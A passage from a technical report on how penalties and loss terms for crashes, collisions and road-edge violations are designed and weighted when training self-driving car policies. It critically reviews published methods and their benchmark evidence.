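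Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes, and doesn't describe using it in training. A developer could use it that way by simulating the policy and the reference driver in the same conflict and penalising any harm the policy causes beyond what the reference driver would have caused. The penalty would then be zero for a crash that no careful person could have avoided, even if a machine could have avoided it by reacting faster, so this approach would waste one of the main advantages of automation.

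The result also depends heavily on the details of the reference driver. Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². A driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds stops after 19 metres, while one who takes 1 second hits the child at about 35 km/h. A policy that hits the child at 35 km/h has therefore made a grave error if the reference is the first driver, but has done as well as could be expected if it is the second.

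Existing models do differ in this way. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Waymo staff, describes a test of two reference driver models from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. Compared with human drivers in recorded traffic, one model generally responded to hazards too late and the other too early.

Matching human behaviour more closely would not fully solve the problem. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish empirical expectations, about what drivers will do, from normative expectations, about what they ought to do. Recordings of attentive drivers are evidence for empirical expectations, but someone still has to make the normative judgement of which recorded drivers were careful enough.

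### The indifference test

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked in the opposite direction, starting with reward functions that researchers had already used in reinforcement learning and calculating the crash rate that would be acceptable under each one.

The test compares three trips. In the first, the car stays parked. In the second, it reaches its destination. In the third, it drives well until it crashes halfway. If $G$ is a trip's total reward and $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

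$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

If a policy earns +1 per kilometre and −100 per crash, then on a 20-kilometre trip it earns 0 by staying parked, 20 by arriving, and 10 − 100 = −90 by crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving, $p$, is about 0.82, so this reward favours driving even if almost one trip in five ends in a crash. At that point there are 4.5 successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 90 kilometres and the crashed trip adds 10, which gives one crash per 100 kilometres.

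If each kilometre adds $b$ to the reward and each crash subtracts $c$, driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the car averages more than $c/b$ kilometres per crash, regardless of the trip's length. A developer can therefore choose an acceptable crash rate and calculate the penalty from it.

Penalties calculated this way from real death rates are very large. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put road deaths at about one per 74 million miles of driving in the US and one per 192 million miles in the UK. With a reward of +1 per kilometre, ruling out anything worse than the US average would require a penalty of about 119 million per death. For the UK average, the penalty would be about 309 million. A standard based on careful drivers would require a larger penalty, as would one for safer roads. In Pennsylvania, the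 death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

People drive willingly at today's crash rates, so the point of indifference, at which they would just as soon stay at home, is presumably higher than the human crash rate. A legal standard doesn't identify that point either, because it sets the minimum safety a car has to meet. Knox and colleagues use human behaviour only for very rough bounds. US society permits 16- and 17-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving, so they place the acceptable crash rate between the rate for drivers of that age in general and the rate for drunk drivers of that age. They estimate that the second rate is 37 times the first, which leaves the right penalty uncertain by the same factor.

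The threshold also doesn't predict how often the trained policy will crash, because even a modest penalty will lead a policy to avoid a crash when doing so sacrifices little reward. The penalty determines how much progress the policy should give up for a given reduction in crash risk. At −100 per crash, giving up 10 metres of progress, which would earn a reward of 0.01, is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a crash by at least 1 in 10,000. Penalties that look large can therefore still permit a good deal of risk when driving cautiously takes more time.

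In imitation learning, the penalty sets a trade-off between collisions and other errors too, but it is harder to interpret. If the loss is the squared trajectory error plus $\lambda$ times the probability of a collision, a $\lambda$ of 100 m² makes a one-percentage-point drop in that probability count as much as a 1 m² drop in squared error. Traffic statistics don't provide a way to convert collisions into square metres, so developers mostly have to find $\lambda$ by experiment.

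### Nine published reward functions

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 in detail, mostly with help from the original researchers. The calculation was possible for nine of the 10 reward functions.

Seven of the nine gave a higher total reward for crashing halfway than for staying parked. This can happen when the reward collected before the crash exceeds the penalty. The +1 and −100 example has the same flaw on long trips. A car that crashes halfway through a 300-kilometre journey ends with 150 − 100 = 50 points, while a parked car gets none.

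Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers would have been acceptable. Multiplying by the factor of 37 gives 74,000 times the estimated crash rate for 16- and 17-year-old drivers in general.

The comparison is inexact because the human figures count collisions reported to the police, whereas a simulator may register every light contact. One of the nine papers also presented its task as a racing game, which Knox and colleagues agree should not have to meet real-world standards. Accounting for these differences would narrow the gap, but a factor of 2,000 is too large for them to explain fully. More importantly, the nine papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe academic research, so they are weak evidence about the rewards that companies use now.

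How researchers chose the numbers helps explain the result. Eight teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. This method favours whatever penalty lets the algorithm learn in the time available, without considering what crash rate would be acceptable.

In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function also included terms to make learning easier, which rewarded or penalised habits such as staying near the centre of the lane. Such terms can weaken a crash penalty without anyone changing it. If the policy earns +1 per kilometre for progress and another +4 per kilometre for keeping to the centre, it can crash every 20 kilometres, instead of every 100, and still break even against a crash penalty of 100.

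### When caution costs too much

A very large penalty can prevent a policy from learning to drive, because policies crash often at the start of training. If a policy receives a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 100 per crash, and it crashes every 50 kilometres, its average reward per kilometre is 1 − 100/50 = −1, and its best available choice is not to move. A parked car gathers no driving experience, so the policy may never improve enough for driving to have a positive average reward.

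Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually. With a penalty of 25, the same policy earns 0.5 per kilometre and keeps driving. Once it has improved to one crash per 500 kilometres, a penalty of 250 gives the same 0.5, and the developer can continue until the penalty reaches its intended value. That final value should come from the level of risk that people accept, and the smaller values are only a temporary aid to learning. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, such as one trained by imitation. They don't test either proposal.

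Training on many dangerous scenes makes the problem worse. Suppose a policy crashes once per million kilometres on ordinary roads, but once per thousand in a simulator full of hazards. If it earns 1 per kilometre and loses 100,000 per crash, it averages 0.9 per kilometre on the road and −99 in the simulator. The policy therefore learns in training to stay parked, even though the penalty is reasonable for the road.

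Excessive caution also causes problems after training. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints that Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars had braked unexpectedly while using driver-assistance features. The complaints show that needless braking happens on the road, where it can lead to a rear-end collision, though they don't show that a training penalty caused the braking.

A penalty can easily fail to cover that danger. Under NAVSIM's at-fault rule, for instance, a policy that caused such a crash by braking for no reason would receive no collision penalty. It would lose only some points for progress and perhaps some for comfort.

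Cars that stop in the wrong place can also endanger people who are nowhere near them. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services, including blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Some of the incidents involved too little caution, with cars driving straight into emergency scenes. But Koopman lists robotaxis that block emergency vehicles by stopping in a traffic lane as an example of cars reducing their own risk by increasing someone else's. A penalty that counts only the car's own collisions would encourage that behaviour.

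Milder caution is harder to judge. Waymo's reinforcement-learning policy was safer but made somewhat less progress, and Bosch's researchers attributed SafeDrive's fall in rank on Bench2Drive to caution, though on thin evidence. The Department for Transport reports that one respondent to an earlier British call for evidence suggested overcautious cars might provoke other drivers to drive aggressively. If so, a penalty could make the car safer while making the road around it more dangerous, but a single response is not evidence that this happens.

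### Net risk and who bears it

The report so far has treated harm as one total. Many developers and policymakers also judge self-driving cars by whether they cause less harm overall than human drivers. Specialists call this standard a positive risk balance, and in 2017 the German government's ethics commission made it a condition for licensing automated cars.

The case for net risk is that every death counts equally. A rule that rejects a change because one group does worse can leave more people dead. Some researchers go further and argue for deploying self-driving cars as soon as they are measurably safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen, who disagree, cite a well-known report that used a 10% improvement as its example. Net risk also suits machine learning, because an algorithm can minimise a single total.

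Koopman's main objection is a thought experiment in which self-driving cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He thinks the public would reject this, and with good reason, despite the 30,000 lives saved.

The example combines several things that people may object to: the victims are children, the cars break the law, and the deaths follow a pattern that engineers could presumably fix. The last matters most for judging net risk, because a fix, if one is available, would also lower the total, so someone who cares only about net risk should want it too. The two views conflict only when protecting one group causes more deaths elsewhere.

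Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of this conflict, in which a self-driving car "kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 additional pedestrians". If all deaths count equally, this is a net gain of 900 lives. A developer who wanted to protect pedestrians could give their deaths a weight $w$, and the change would then count as harmful if $100w > 1{,}000$, or $w > 10$. But even with a weight of 11, it would count as beneficial if it saved 1,200 occupants instead of 1,000. No fixed weight can guarantee that pedestrians never end up worse off, because a large enough benefit to occupants always outweighs the harm.

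For this reason Koopman rejects any single weighted total, however well chosen the weights. He proposes several minimum requirements, all of which a car must meet. These include being no worse than human drivers overall, not substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group, and not breaking road rules without justification. In training, these requirements would be limits instead of penalties, which calls for a different kind of objective.

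Public bodies have partly adopted this view. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. Britain's draft principles are weaker. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, quote the relevant principle, which calls for avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, and the draft sets no numerical limit.

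A strict version of the rule depends on how one divides people into groups, and with enough groups almost any change will make one of them slightly worse off. The rule is also hard to check, because deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive a very long way to estimate its overall death rate, and even further to estimate the rate for cyclists or children. In practice, developers would have to rely on less serious crashes and near misses, and assume that these predict deaths in each group.

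Protecting others doesn't always require a large sacrifice from the car's occupants. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a planner in 683 simulated scenarios. The study defined risk as expected collision severity and calculated it separately for the self-driving car and for everyone else. One version minimised only the car's risk, another only the risk to others, and the third minimised the average of the two.

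Compared with the version that considered only the car, averaging cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5–8.7%. The version that considered only other people had the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car. Changing whose harm the planner considered therefore changed how the car drove, even though the planner had no extra information about the traffic.

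These percentages come from a risk formula rather than injury data. The other road users didn't react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues chose by hand how well each road user could predict the car's movements. The planner also optimised its route directly instead of learning from examples, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a trained policy. But a training penalty based only on damage to the self-driving car would still treat hitting a cyclist as a minor accident.

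## Loss terms for dangerous directions, collisions and leaving the road

Once a developer has decided how much worse one error is than another, the most direct way to use that ratio is to change the loss formula. One option is to penalise each metre of error more heavily when the error is in a dangerous direction. Another is to keep the imitation loss and add terms that depend on how close the plan comes to other road users or to the edge of the road. Researchers usually introduce such terms together with other changes, such as new training data or a safety check that runs while the car drives, so the reported improvement is often weak evidence about the effect of the term itself.

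### A higher cost in one direction

Suppose a policy has to plan where to stop behind a queue. Let $y$ be the human's stopping point, in metres ahead of the car's present position, and $q$ the policy's. Stopping too late, beyond the human's point, costs 9 per metre, and stopping too early costs 1 per metre:

$$\ell(q,y)=\begin{cases}9\,(q-y) & \text{if } q>y\\ y-q & \text{if } q\le y\end{cases}$$

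In situations that look the same to the policy, human drivers stop at different points, but the policy has to choose one value of $q$. Write $F(q)$ for the probability that the human stops short of $q$. Moving the plan forward raises the loss by 9 per metre in those cases and lowers it by 1 per metre in the rest, so the slope of the expected loss is

$$9F(q)-\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr)=10F(q)-1$$

The slope is zero when $F(q)=0.1$, so the best plan is the 10th percentile of human stopping points. With equal penalties, it would be the median. In general, the best percentile is the penalty for stopping early divided by the sum of the two penalties. Statisticians call this loss the quantile or pinball loss.

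If human stopping points are normally distributed with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the plan stops at about 17.4 metres. Raising the cost ratio elevenfold, from 9 to 99, moves the plan to the 1st percentile, at about 15.3 metres, which adds only about 2 metres of margin.

The size of the shift depends on how unpredictable the human is, not on how dangerous the situation is. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the plan moves back by only 13 centimetres. If the policy's inputs determine the human's stopping point exactly, the plan doesn't move at all, because copying the human incurs no loss. The policy would therefore stop half a metre from a concrete barrier if people reliably did so, but would stop well short at an empty junction where people's habits vary.

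This extra caution is sensible when fog or a dirty camera makes the stopping point harder to predict. But a network large enough to memorise its training recordings has almost no error on them by the end of training. The asymmetry then has little effect, even though the policy will still make errors on new roads.

There are smooth versions of the same idea. An asymmetric quadratic loss charges $9(q-y)^2$ for stopping late and $(y-q)^2$ for stopping early. In the example it gives a plan of about 18.3 metres, closer to the mean than the pinball loss does, because small overshoots cost very little once squared. The LINEX (linear-exponential) loss is

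$$\ell(e)=\exp(ae)-ae-1,\qquad e=q-y$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the asymmetry. It grows roughly exponentially for late stops and linearly for early ones. With $a=1$ per metre, stopping 2 metres late costs 3.9 times as much as stopping 2 metres early, and at 4 metres the ratio is 16. For a normal target, the best plan lies $a\sigma^2/2$ before the mean, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so here it is 18 metres. The exponential makes this loss fragile. An error of 10 metres costs about 22,000, so one recording with a wrong position could outweigh thousands of correct ones.

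None of these losses accounts for what is around the car. Stopping too far forward is usually worse than stopping short, but a car that stops short of where the human did could end up on a railway crossing. Neither sideways direction is worse in general, since there may be a kerb on the right in one scene and a cyclist on the left in the next.

### A higher cost for large errors

A loss can also depend on the size of the error but not its direction. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, tried this on the related problem of predicting where pedestrians will walk. Their loss for each coordinate is the squared error $e^2$ for errors up to 1 metre and $1.2\,e^2$ for larger errors.

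The loss penalises errors towards the road and away from it equally, although a car is far more likely to hit someone if it wrongly expects a pedestrian to stay on the pavement than if it wrongly expects the pedestrian to step out. It also treats the two coordinates separately, so a prediction that is 0.9 metres off in both gets no extra penalty, even though it is 1.27 metres from the truth.

Avineri and colleagues used drone recordings of one junction in Aachen, Germany. Their network, a recurrent model known as an LSTM, received 1.6 seconds of a pedestrian's movement and predicted the next 2.4 seconds. Changing only the loss had these effects on 59,095 test samples:

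| Measure | Standard squared error | Thresholded loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.210 m | 0.190 m |
| Error at the last step | 0.550 m | 0.503 m |
| Samples with an average error above 1 m | 247 | 161 |
| Samples with a last-step error above 1 m | 7,521 | 6,033 |

The number of samples with a large average error fell by 35%, while the average error fell by 10%. The 57% reduction reported in the study also includes the effect of a different network and extra inputs about approaching vehicles and crossing places, which cut the number of these samples from 161 to 107.

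The drop from 247 to 161 is less reliable than it looks. A new sample starts every 0.2 seconds, so the samples overlap, and a few pedestrians with unusual movements could account for most of the 247. Only about a fifth of the site's 2,099 recorded pedestrians were in the test set. It is also surprising that penalising a minority of errors 20% more improved the average by almost 10%. Avineri and colleagues don't report how long they trained the final models or how much results vary between runs, so part of the improvement could come from training length or chance. They also describe no separate data for choosing the threshold and multiplier, which may have favoured the new loss.

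### How a collision term moves the plan

To make the cost depend on the surroundings, developers add terms to the imitation loss. Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, did this with DiffusionDrive, a policy that starts from noisy versions of typical trajectories and refines them in two steps. Their loss is

$$L=L_{\text{base}}+\lambda_{\text{road}}L_{\text{road}}+\lambda_{\text{col}}L_{\text{col}}+\lambda_{\text{comf}}L_{\text{comf}}$$

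where $L_{\text{base}}$ is DiffusionDrive's original loss and the last term penalises jerk above a limit. For a single scene with $T$ waypoints and $N$ other road users, the collision term is

$$L_{\text{col}}=\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\;d_{\text{col}}-d_{t,n})$$

Here $d_{t,n}$ is the distance between the planned position at step $t$ and the recorded position of road user $n$ at the same moment, and $d_{\text{col}}$ is a threshold.

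If the threshold is 3 metres and a waypoint lies 2.5 metres from a cyclist, that pair adds 0.5 to the sum. Moving the waypoint 10 centimetres further away would reduce this to 0.4. The gradient with respect to the waypoint's position therefore points straight at the cyclist, and a training step pushes the waypoint the opposite way. The chain rule converts that push into changes in the network's parameters, so the next plan for a similar scene leaves a little more room.

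Unlike a yes-or-no collision check, the distance provides a gradient, even before contact. Beyond 3 metres, the maximum is zero, so the term does not keep pushing the car further from everyone else.

Because this formula averages over road users, the space a cyclist gets can depend on how many others are on the street. Suppose the human passed the cyclist at 2.5 metres, so that the imitation loss is lowest at 2.5 metres and the collision term is lowest at 3. Between these distances, each metre the waypoint moves away from the cyclist raises an L1 imitation loss by $1/T$ and lowers the weighted collision term by $\lambda_{\text{col}}/(TN)$. Both slopes are constant, so the best plan stays at 2.5 metres if $\lambda_{\text{col}}$ is below $N$ and moves all the way to 3 metres if it is above $N$. With a weight of 10, the same cyclist would get the extra space on a street with five other road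 users but not on one with twenty. Sural and Rajkumar don't publish their weights or thresholds, so it is unclear whether their $\lambda_{\text{col}}$ is above or below $N$.

A single distance threshold also works badly for cars. Two cars driving normally side by side in neighbouring lanes may have centres 3.5 metres apart, while two cars 4.5 metres long touch nose to tail when their centres are 4.5 metres apart. A threshold of 4 metres would penalise the first pair, but would penalise the second pair only after they had collided.

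*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an older policy, had already dealt with both problems. Its collision term uses separate thresholds for the sideways and lengthways gaps, so the policy can keep more distance ahead than beside it. At each step the term counts only the closest road user within range, so the presence of others doesn't dilute the penalty. Two further terms penalise coming too close to the road boundary and driving at an angle to the lane.

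VAD takes the future positions of other road users from its own predictions instead of the recording, and uses only the most probable movement for each. *PPAD* (2023) instead calculates the collision loss for every predicted movement and multiplies each loss by that movement's probability. If an oncoming car has a 60% chance of going straight and a 40% chance of turning across the policy's path, VAD's term leaves out the turn, while PPAD's gives it a weight of 0.4. This is the expected-harm calculation from the previous section, except that it uses closeness instead of severity.

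Jiang and colleagues reported that VAD had a collision rate of 0.22% on nuScenes, 29% lower than UniAD's 0.31%, and an average error of 0.72 metres, compared with UniAD's 1.03. The two systems differ throughout, so the safety terms could explain at most part of the gap. Much of it probably comes from differences in scoring. *PPAD* reports that VAD had a collision rate of 0.42% and an error of 1.07 metres under UniAD's protocol, both worse than UniAD's results.

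### Road edges

DriveSafer's road term uses a map mask $M$, which is 1 on the drivable area and 0 elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{road}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-M(\hat p_t)\bigr)$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the planned position at step $t$. A waypoint costs the same whether it is 1 centimetre or 5 metres off the road. As written, this is a yes-or-no term, so it has no gradient except exactly at the edge. Software can blur the edge of a mask so that the value changes gradually, but Sural and Rajkumar don't describe doing so, and a blurred edge would still act only on waypoints very close to it.

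A yes-or-no mask can work if the policy outputs probabilities instead of points. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, an early imitation policy from Waymo, had the network draw a map of squares 20 centimetres wide and estimate for each the probability $B(x,y)$ that the car would cover it. Their road loss multiplies this probability by 1 wherever there is no road, and averages over the map:

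$$L_{\text{onroad}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y}B(x,y)\,\bigl(1-\text{Road}(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the map's width and height in squares. If the network gives a square of pavement a probability of 0.3, lowering it to 0.2 reduces the loss, so there is a gradient even though the mask itself is all or nothing. The collision loss works in the same way, with a mask of the squares that other road users occupy.

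Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, worked with points and used the distance $d$ to the nearest road edge instead. The penalty for a waypoint on the road starts at an outer margin $m_{\text{soft}}$ and grows as

$$\left(\frac{m_{\text{soft}}-d}{m_{\text{soft}}-m_{\text{safe}}}\right)^2$$

Inside a narrower margin $m_{\text{safe}}$, a second penalty based on $1/d$ makes the loss rise much faster. Once the waypoint is off the road, the penalty is a large constant with no gradient, so only the imitation loss moves the waypoint back.

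The constant at least avoids a worse problem, which is that VAD's boundary term, as published, can push a waypoint further off the road. The term is $\max(0,\delta-d)$, where $\delta$ is a threshold and $d$ is the unsigned distance to the nearest boundary line. Reducing this loss increases $d$, which moves a waypoint that has already crossed the line further from the road. Making $d$ negative outside the road would give the right direction on both sides of the line.

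Xing and colleagues are unusual in testing their road term separately. They gave it a weight of 0.2, against 1 for imitation, and removed it from two versions of the policy:

| Version of DRIFT | Road compliance | Progress | Time-to-collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 97.6 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 89.6 |
| Without the road term | 97.6 | 83.3 | 95.0 | 89.4 |
| Without the trajectory generator | 97.6 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 89.2 |
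| Without either | 97.2 | 83.8 | 94.3 | 89.1 |

The term added 0.2 points to the PDMS in the full policy and 0.1 points in the simpler one. The simpler policy stayed on the road slightly more often, but road compliance didn't change in the full policy. The full policy's gain came from progress, and there is no obvious reason for a road-edge penalty to improve that. Re-running the same trained policy with ten different sets of random inputs produced PDMS values from 89.48 to 89.64, a range about as wide as the gain. Variation between training runs would add to this spread, so the term may have no effect on the overall score.

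DriveSafer's improvement was much larger. Out of 12,146 NAVSIM test scenes, DiffusionDrive scored zero in 653 and DriveSafer in 340, a fall of 48%. The PDMS rose from 88.1 to 90.3. The 313 scenes that no longer scored zero are 2.6% of the total, so if each went from zero to about 0.9, they would account for nearly all of the rise. Sural and Rajkumar therefore achieved their aim of reducing severe failures rather than improving ordinary plans.

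The loss terms probably did not cause this improvement. Scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, but the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3, and the time-to-collision score fell from 94.7 to 94.6. The large improvement was therefore in road compliance, where the loss term has hardly any gradient, while collisions barely changed even though the collision term has a usable one.

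A more likely cause is the safety check that DriveSafer runs while driving. The check takes the policy's preferred trajectory, creates variants by changing its heading and speed by up to about 5% and shifting it sideways by less than a metre, and adds the policy's second and third choices. It scores all of them using a map and the predicted movements of other road users, then picks the safest. A small shift is often enough to fix a plan that clips a kerb, so the check is well suited to keeping the car on the road. It also relies on the map, which NAVSIM doesn't normally give a policy. Sural and Rajkumar credit both the loss terms and the check, but they publish no results for the loss terms without the check, and the results they do publish are better explained by the check.

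### Why good demonstrations can leave a safety term idle

The training data weakens both collision and road terms, because recorded human drivers almost never crash or leave the road. Where the human kept more than the threshold distance from everything, the human's path gives zero loss on both the imitation term and the safety terms. The added terms then don't change which plan is best, only how strongly training corrects certain errors before the policy learns that plan. Bansal and colleagues noted that their collision loss would be useful only early in training, before the policy had learned to stay near the human's path.

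To fix this, they created bad situations on purpose. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point and the original start and end. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. In these examples the safety losses had errors to correct, and the policy also learned how to return to its lane.

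Altered paths create a conflict, however, because the imitation loss rewards the policy for copying them, including any collisions. Bansal and colleagues gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight. They also tried weakening imitation further, either by halving the weight of the imitation losses or by switching those losses off for a random half of the examples, which they call imitation dropout.

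They compared five versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. In one, the policy had to steer around a parked car:

- Plain imitation hit the parked car in about half the runs and sometimes got stuck behind it.
- Adding the altered paths left the collision rate at about half.
- Adding the safety losses as well, with the same weight as imitation, still left it at about half.
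- Halving the imitation weight made little difference.
- Imitation dropout reduced the rate to 10%.

Bansal and colleagues point out that the car may not have had time to avoid the collision in the fastest approaches, so some of the remaining 10% may have been unavoidable.

In a test that started the car in a bad position on a curve, plain imitation never recovered. The two versions trained on altered paths at full imitation weight recovered in half the runs, one with the safety losses and one without, so this improvement came from the data. The two versions with weaker imitation recovered every time. When the car had to slow down behind a slower one, the version with dropout twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road, while the version with half the imitation weight did better.

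The advantage of dropout is hard to explain. Switching a loss off half the time gives it the same average weight as halving it permanently, so the two versions minimise the same expected loss. The difference could come from how the optimiser responds to individual examples, or from chance differences between two training runs. The test covered twenty variations of one situation, made from four locations and five speeds, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It shows more clearly that adding safety losses at equal weight had no measurable effect on the parked-car collisions.

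The version with dropout also had a larger distance error on ordinary recordings than plain imitation, although it drove better in most of the closed-loop tests. A developer who selected the policy by trajectory error would have kept the version that hit the parked car half the time.

### Learning from crashes that nobody avoided

Researchers can also create dangerous examples by generating whole crash scenes, but these come without a human path worth copying. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a training method called SafeFusion. They used a generative model to produce 53,510 scenes from written descriptions of crashes, then kept 1,902 in which the vehicles followed their lanes, a collision occurred, and at least one possible trajectory would have avoided it. They trained on 1,702 of these and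 tested on the other 200.

SafeFusion's policy chooses from a fixed list of trajectories. Before training, a simulator runs every trajectory on the list in every scene and records whether it causes a collision, leaves the road, makes progress and so on. The network learns to predict these results. For a recorded result $\hat S$ of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability $S$, the loss is

$$-\hat S\log S-(1-\hat S)\log(1-S)$$

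This is another way to use the simulator's yes-or-no collision signal. The signal has no gradient, but the network's predicted probability does, because it can change smoothly between 0 and 1. The method needs no human demonstrations, so Wang and colleagues removed the imitation loss.

They report a 56% improvement in crash-prone scenes, from a PDM Score of 0.266 to 0.415. The starting point is a policy that had the imitation loss and no crash scenes in its training, so the comparison combines two changes. Their results allow a rough separation:

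| Training | Score on crash scenes | At-fault collision score | Score on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With imitation, no crash scenes | 0.266 | 0.480 | 0.831 |
| Without imitation, no crash scenes | 0.336 | 0.530 | 0.833 |
| Without imitation, crash scenes added | 0.415 | 0.625 | 0.832 |

Dropping imitation accounted for nearly half of the gain, 0.070 out of 0.149. Crash scenes improved the score by 24% relative to the middle row, but that figure also includes the effect of extra training, since SafeFusion starts from an already trained policy and continues for another 100 passes through the data.

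How often the crash scenes appeared in training also mattered. Simply merging them with the ordinary data gave 0.346, barely better than having none, while drawing about one batch in eleven from them gave the full 0.415. Both used the same formula for each trajectory's loss.

The test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, which favours SafeFusion. Wang and colleagues also tested it on difficult scenes from ordinary recordings, where the score rose from 0.264 to 0.400, but they had chosen those scenes because the original policy failed in them. Almost any retrained policy would do better on a set selected that way, because some of the original failures are borderline cases that a slightly different policy might pass. More encouragingly, the score on ordinary scenes barely changed. The policy still did badly on the crash scenes, with a collision score of 0.625 out of 1.

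### Imitating the time to collision

A fixed distance threshold doesn't account for speed. With a gap of 5 metres, a car closing at 10 km/h has 1.8 seconds before contact, and one closing at 50 km/h has 0.36 seconds. Time-to-collision combines distance and speed in one number. Recordings of human driving show how much time-to-collision careful and less careful drivers keep.

Fan, Li and Wang, in *Risk-Aware Self-Consistent Imitation Learning for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving*, a method published in 2024, trained a policy called RaSc to reproduce these human margins. Besides planning its own path and predicting everyone else's, the network estimates the time-to-collision between pairs of road users one second ahead. Training adds three things to ordinary imitation:

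1. A loss compares the estimated times with those in the recording. It covers both whether the time is under 10 seconds and, if so, how long it is.
2. A self-consistency loss compares the estimates with the times implied by the network's own planned and predicted paths. This connects the estimates to the plan, so that a path that would bring the car too close to another vehicle conflicts with the network's own estimate.
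3. Late in training, a selection step keeps scenes in which the estimates and the paths disagree and drops some of the others.

Fan and colleagues added these one at a time and tested each version on nuPlan in closed loop, with replayed traffic:

| Training | Standard scenes: score | Standard scenes: no at-fault collision | Hard scenes: score | Hard scenes: no at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
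| Path imitation only | 79 | 87 | 66 | 82 |
| With human time-to-collision | 83 | 93 | 72 | 85 |
| With self-consistency as well | 85 | 95 | 73 | 88 |
| With scene selection as well | 86 | 97 | 75 | 90 |

The time-to-collision loss made the largest single difference to both overall scores. It cut the shortfall in the collision measure from 13 points to 7 on the standard scenes and from 18 to 15 on the hard scenes. This is better evidence that adding a loss term helps than DriveSafer or VAD provides, because the rest of the training stayed the same. However, Fan and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

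However, the loss penalises the network equally for overestimating and underestimating a human's margin, so it teaches the network to be as cautious as people are. Fan and colleagues intended this, because a policy that always maximises time-to-collision would drive too slowly. Part of the benefit may also come from having to estimate when two vehicles would meet. This forces the network to represent their speeds and directions accurately, which could improve its planning even if every error carried the same penalty.

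RaSc's advantage shrank when the other traffic reacted. On the standard scenes with reactive traffic, it scored 75, slightly below the 77 scored by PlanTF, a policy trained by path imitation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RaSc's reliance on predicting other drivers, because the simulated vehicles follow a simple rule and behave differently from the people in the recordings.

### Gains from vehicle control and training scenes

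All of these terms are computed on the planned path, which the car may not follow exactly. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how a simulated car responds to steering, throttle and brake commands and built a differentiable model of those responses. They trained a policy called DIVA on the motion this model predicts, so the gradient also passes through the car's response. DIVA scored 86.7 on Bench2Drive, 3.3 points above a widely used earlier method, with about half the jerk and 64% less switching of the brakes. A developer who adds a collision term and replaces the controller at the same time could easily attribute an improvement to the wrong change.

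Training scenes can have an even larger effect. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generated dangerous scenes that targeted the weaknesses of particular policies and used them for training. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test of near-crash situations, the collision rate of the SparseDrive policy fell from 28.0% to 12.2%. For DiffusionDrive, the policy on which DriveSafer builds, it fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. The improvement appeared with every random seed tested, and the average error on ordinary nuScenes recordings rose by at most 0.06 metres.

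More training alone doesn't explain these results. The study also trained both models on dangerous scenes that weren't aimed at a particular policy, keeping the original recorded path as the one to copy. SparseDrive's collision rate fell to 19.1%, but DiffusionDrive's stayed at 38.8%. Training on those scenes still gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate in an open-loop test of the same kind of danger.

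## Giving dangerous training examples more weight

Loss terms can make the penalty for an error depend on what is around the car, but dangerous scenes are still rare in the training data. A simple remedy is to keep the same loss formula and give dangerous scenes more weight.

### Weighted averages and repeated scenes

Let $\ell_i$ be the policy's loss on scene $i$ and $w_i$ the scene's weight. Training then minimises

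$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i$$

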